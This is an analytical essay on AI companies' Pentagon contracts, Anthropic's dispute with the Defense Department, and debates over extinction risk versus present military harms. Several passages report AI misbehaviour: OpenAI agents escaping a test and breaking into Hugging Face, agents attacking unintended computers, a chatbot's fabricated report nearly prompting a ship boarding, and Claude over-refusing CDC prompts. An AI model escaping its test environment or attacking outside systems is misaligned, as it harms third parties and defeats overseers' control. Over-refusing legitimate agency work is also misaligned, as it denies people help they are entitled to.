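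When The Intercept asked whether the document with this clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

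OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's denial is narrower because it would still be true if a later amendment had replaced the clause. The February 27 version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

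Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for models that would rarely refuse. Whether OpenAI ever agreed is unresolved. The signed paper and the lawyer's first answer suggest it did, while the later correction and two denials suggest it did not. The correct P00003 would do much to settle the question.

The phrase is also ambiguous. Khlaaf thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". But some refusals are mistakes given who the customer is. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A military customer could want fewer refusals for equally ordinary reasons, or because it wants help choosing targets. Nothing in the released text shows which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

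### Anthropic's refusal and the money at stake

Anthropic refused to sign despite an explicit threat, a deadline and competitors ready to take its place. Its refusal is evidence against the claim that AI companies drop their limits whenever a government customer appears.

The court record shows that Anthropic had conceded a good deal before that point. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic then offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The pattern Biddle describes fits most of Anthropic's limits, but not the two the company considered essential.

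Biddle's answer, so far as he has given one, is that Anthropic still wants military work, which is true. Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the two sides were "very close". By April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. But Anthropic never claimed to oppose military work, so wanting such work does not explain why it kept two limits even though they lost it a contract.

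The 2025 contract alone gave Anthropic little financial reason to comply. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. Citing a securities filing, Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later. $25 million is less than 2 percent of the first figure and about 0.15 percent of the second.

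Contract ceilings understate the government market, however. Anthropic also sold to civilian agencies and through contractors who built Claude into their own products. It told the court that the full set of government measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company suing over its losses has reason to estimate high, and Lin's injunction in March limited the damage. Still, the risk of losing this wider market is a much stronger incentive than the contract itself. That makes a financial motive more plausible for the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms, and makes it harder to argue that Anthropic risked little money by refusing them.

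The episode supports Biddle's view of governance better than his view of companies' behavior. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon went to other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic within weeks. A voluntary limit binds only the company that adopts it, so it cannot stop the military from buying the same capability elsewhere.

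### The case for leaving the decision to governments

Many people in national security think Biddle worries about the wrong party. They think elected governments should decide how the military uses a lawful technology, and that a vendor that overrides them is the danger to democracy. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, its senior fellow Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

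Anthropic largely concedes the part of this argument that concerns democratic authority. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another vendor. The disagreement is over whether a company can sell its model for some lawful uses and withhold it for others. Companies routinely sell products with conditions, but Thayer would reply that a military cannot easily replace a supplier during a war.

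This raises a practical worry that a supplier's restrictions could fail the military in a crisis. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, it is a strong argument against the arrangement, because the military might have to wait for a vendor to answer the phone during an attack. Reuters reported that the appeals court's majority similarly cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

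The evidence for that danger is thin. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behavior before delivery, but any supplier could do that. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is also true of every supplier's technology, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. OpenAI may even have more control under its deal, because it runs and updates the safety systems while the Pentagon is using them.

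Supporters of military AI also argue that rivals will use it regardless. OpenAI gave this reason for its deal, writing that potential adversaries were increasingly using AI and that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models". This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy capable models, but a weaker one for removing two restrictions. Anthropic held that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and a weapon that makes bad mistakes gives little advantage over a rival.

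Many people who want a strong military opposed punishing Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate its competitor. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former senior national security officials. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, criticized officials for making "flimsy" allegations that businesses threaten security. Lin held that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. One can consistently believe that the Pentagon should have walked away from the deal and that it should not have tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands,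 according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Khlaaf, one of the critics of AI companies Biddle quotes most often, agrees with Thayer that Amodei and Altman should not set the rules of war. She told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations could make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including what guardrails apply to a state's military use of AI. But Thayer would leave the rules to officials accountable to the president and the public, while Khlaaf wants independent assessment of the risks.

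Biddle disagrees with the national-security view about how much the word "lawful" limits the government. Thayer's argument depends on the law setting real limits and on voters being able to punish officials who exceed them. Biddle replies with cases in which officials interpreted the law generously and in secret, such as the warrantless purchase of location data, and voters cannot punish what they don't know about. Anthropic raised a different problem in its emails to Michael, writing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, even officials who read the law correctly and obey it could use AI to watch Americans on a scale that Congress never considered. Thayer's own principle, that accountable officials should set the terms, would then be a reason for Congress to update the law rather than leave the question to the Pentagon's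 lawyers.

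## Extinction warnings, the race with China, and the AI-safety reply

Biddle also argues that AI companies benefit from the dangers they choose to talk about. Their executives warn that future AI could kill everyone, or that China could build it first. In Biddle's view, these warnings advertise the technology's power, discourage regulation, and draw attention away from how armed forces already use it. Many people who take extinction risk seriously disagree, although some of them have helped with Biddle's reporting.

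### Killing by accident and killing on purpose

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. At the trial in spring 2026, he testified that AI "could kill us all". Biddle replied in The Intercept that such warnings "overlook the deadly present". News of Google's classified deal with the Pentagon had come out the same week, and Biddle concluded that executives fear AI "killing by accident" while supporting its use "to kill on purpose". His main example was Iran, where Claude had "suggested hundreds of targets" and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post.

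These attitudes are less contradictory than they sound. Most people who think a country needs an army accept some deliberate killing, and they can still object to AI killing everyone. The contrast is more persuasive as an argument about reliability. If a model is unpredictable enough to frighten its developers, they have a reason to keep it away from targeting. Anthropic made roughly this argument about fully autonomous weapons.

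Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Biddle that existing models were "already pushing policymakers and militaries toward nuclear escalation". The most publicized evidence for this comes from simulations at King's College London, where researchers found that language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A model's choices in a war game don't show that it has influenced any real official. The commentary also argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has led researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats, so worries about military AI can be called a distraction too.

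### Anthropic's authoritarian investor

In May 2026 Anthropic argued in a policy paper that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. Biddle responded in June with *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* in The Intercept, pointing out that the paper did not mention one of the company's investors. MGX, an AI investment firm tied to Abu Dhabi's ruling family, had taken part in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February and its $65 billion round in May. Abu Dhabi is the capital of the United Arab Emirates, which bans political parties and uses AI extensively to watch its population.

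Amodei had explained his reasoning in a 2025 memo that Wired obtained. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He conceded that Gulf money would strengthen "dictators" and give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company, but expected "a very large benefit" from the capital. He dismissed the likely charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache".

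This is better evidence of a financial motive than Biddle has for most of the changes in military policy, because Amodei himself names the benefit. But it concerns who may invest in Anthropic, not what customers may do with Claude. Biddle concedes that MGX invested late, so its stake is probably small and its influence limited. Amodei could sincerely want democracies to lead in AI and still take Gulf money because staying ahead is so expensive.

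More broadly, Biddle charges that the industry uses the race with China as a "cudgel against regulation". Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told him that Washington will regulate more lightly if companies can present their profits as a matter of national security. Tokson generally supports restricting chip exports to China, so someone can accept much of the case for competing with China and still distrust how companies use it.

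*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that talk of an AI arms race now serves as an excuse to abandon the safety standards that defense systems still have to meet. Those standards are based on the work of American nuclear researchers, who devised the first formal methods for deciding how much risk a dangerous technology may pose. They did that work during an actual arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition alone is a poor reason to drop safety thresholds.

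But Anthropic is an imperfect example of a company using China to avoid regulation, because Amodei has asked Congress for binding rules on companies like his own.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received a false intelligence report warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

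Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format made it look like ordinary work. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war".

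Biddle went further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". In the same article, he complained that people who fear AI are vague about how a language model could end humanity, but he is also vague about how the incident could have done so. China would have had to respond to the boarding with force, both sides escalate to nuclear weapons, and the exchange kill everyone. The incident is alarming enough without that, because American forces nearly boarded a nuclear power's ship after nobody had checked a chatbot's answer.

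The incident also suggests that a company could keep to its red lines while its model helped cause a war. Neither of the two limits that Anthropic defended would have applied, because the analyst was not spying on Americans and people decided to send the aircraft. Schuler's account does not identify the chatbot, so the episode doesn't show that any company broke a promise.

The headline of Biddle's article exaggerates when it adds that "No One Seems to Care". *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a news agency story in The Straits Times, covered the incident alongside extinction warnings from Anthropic's staff. Émile Torres, who thinks even a "safe" superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction, wrote about it in *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (2026). According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026),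 the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender used the incident in a Guardian op-ed to argue, much as Biddle had, that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence.

### Companies forecasting their own risks

The companies' ideas about catastrophe could influence military policy through their Pentagon contracts. All four 2025 agreements provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict dangers from AI models they expect to build soon. The stated purpose is to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise", according to The Intercept.

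Khlaaf was referring to this clause when she called self-reporting a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and stressed dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks". She also called letting companies settle questions of risk with "life-or-death consequences" a "subversion of democratic processes".

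The companies have a conflict of interest, because a supplier has an incentive to play up a rival's future model and play down the error rate of the one it is selling. But they also know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does, so the Pentagon should ask for their forecasts. It could also pay someone independent to check them. The Intercept's account describes the clause but no forecast, so it is unclear whether the companies have used these exercises to steer the Pentagon's attention toward extinction or China.

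### The reply from people who fear extinction

People who fear extinction first reply that their fear is sincere. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Straits Times.

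Coxon's resignation is good evidence of sincerity, since people rarely quit their jobs to support their employer's marketing. But it does not completely answer Biddle, because a sincere warning can still help a company. On this point, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT attracted investment in AI and that the faster development then made more people worry about extinction, so the worry need not have caused the hype. It also concedes that extinction talk could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down present harms. Musk's "Terminator" testimony was abstract and about the future, but Biddle complains that Musk ignored present military use, which is not quite the same as playing it down.

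Some AI researchers also opposed the military deals directly. When Google's classified contract became public, Andreas Kirsch and Alex Turner of DeepMind called it "shameful" on X, The Intercept reported. Turner is known for research on whether AI systems tend to seek power, a central question for people who worry about losing control of AI. Biddle's May article describes the "AI safety community" as overlooking current killing, but it then quotes two AI researchers who did not overlook it.

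A deeper reply is that present and future dangers can have the same causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI could increase the risk of extinction from other sources, even without superintelligence. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, asked how anyone would end a war "happening at superhuman speeds" and called human control of warfare essential to a safe transition to more powerful AI. The interview's introduction describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Unlike the analyst who asked about the Chinese ship, Petrov did not trust the machine and decided that the report was a false alarm.

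Accidents in testing could also lead to war, a risk that concerns both Biddle's subject and AI safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI admitted responsibility. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman as saying that people would have called it "an act of cyberwarfare" if the model had been Chinese. A government that misidentified the source of such an attack might retaliate against the wrong country.

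### Does one fear displace the other?

The accusation that extinction warnings distract from AI's immediate harms is older than Biddle's articles. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today, according to *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to such critics. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the accusation in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

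The researchers randomly assigned participants to see five headlines about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than existential ones.

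One result pointed toward distraction, but it was probably noise. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment showed no such drop.

The study is good evidence against the simplest version of Biddle's claim, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about everything else. It is weaker evidence about his actual subject, because the immediate harms it discusses include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not military targeting. Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the result leaves open whether extinction talk affects institutions'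 agendas, funding and regulation. Biddle's argument mostly concerns those institutions. A committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, so hearings on extinction could displace hearings on other harms even if its members worry about both.

Surveys of experts and officials suggest that the two worries often coexist. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them over five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8 percent, ahead of dangerous capabilities at 21.6 percent. The experts clearly still worry about weapons despite the talk of extinction, although that category may have more to do with terrorists and hackers than with lawful military use.

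Some people in the Pentagon also worry about losing control of AI. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents worked for the Defense Department or had done so in the past. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said that troops must "be very careful" about how they use AI to deliver lethal force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). His command employed the analyst behind the ship report, so his concern evidently did not ensure that his staff checked their work.

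### Rogue agents and the Army

Three weeks after the article on the Chinese ship, Biddle (2026) described a program codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. Army Cyber Command wanted AI agents that could move through an adversary's computer systems on their own and "neutralize" targets. In documents for potential contractors, the command wrote that this could mean disabling or deleting a threat, and that the program was "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The program was at an early stage, and the documents described a weapon the Army wanted but did not yet have.

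To explain the danger, Biddle turned to David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. Krueger called the Army's plan "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems had already attacked computers that were not their intended targets. In September, Biddle had mocked the idea that such incidents showed computers acquiring bad intentions, and compared the incidents to a guided missile veering off course. Krueger believes the systems acted "knowingly". An agent that attacks the wrong network is a bad weapon whether or not it does so knowingly.

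The same overlap appears in Biddle's work on the Pentagon contracts. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, told The Intercept that the technology that had been "autonomously hacking websites" weeks earlier was now informing Pentagon decisions. She sees the labs' accidents as a reason to look harder at military use.

### Promises, binding rules and a halt

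Both sides also distrust voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises about safety, security and public trust, most of which they made in 2023. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model.

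A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Some companies may have had good reasons to keep their security measures secret. But Biddle makes the same complaint about the Pentagon contracts, that outsiders cannot tell whether companies are keeping their promises. None of the eight commitments limits military use, and OpenAI earned its top score for a period in which it deleted its ban on "military and warfare". A company can therefore do well on the promises that AI-safety researchers care about while abandoning the promises about military use that Biddle follows.

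The main proposals of 2026 also concentrate on how companies build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Such a law would affect the models the Pentagon buys, but it would not govern how an analyst uses one or which targets a commander approves. The voluntary White House accord is weaker. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could help Biddle's argument if they could examine classified deployments and publish what they found, but an audit of a company's internal controls need not cover its customers.

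Calls for a halt are more drastic, but not necessarily more relevant to current military use. Biddle describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill as a proposal to halt AI development, while Sanders announced it as a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced development. Either version would stop the Pentagon from getting more powerful models for a time, but wouldn't necessarily take away the chatbots it already has. Another bill would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. This might stop a runaway agent, but it would not have helped with the Chinese ship, because nobody knew there was an emergency until officials checked the intelligence.

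Rules for the military would govern these uses more directly. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. That limit applies to governments whichever company supplies the model, but it covers only one decision. CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, Schuler reports. A binding standard would have applied to the analyst's report before any aircraft took off.
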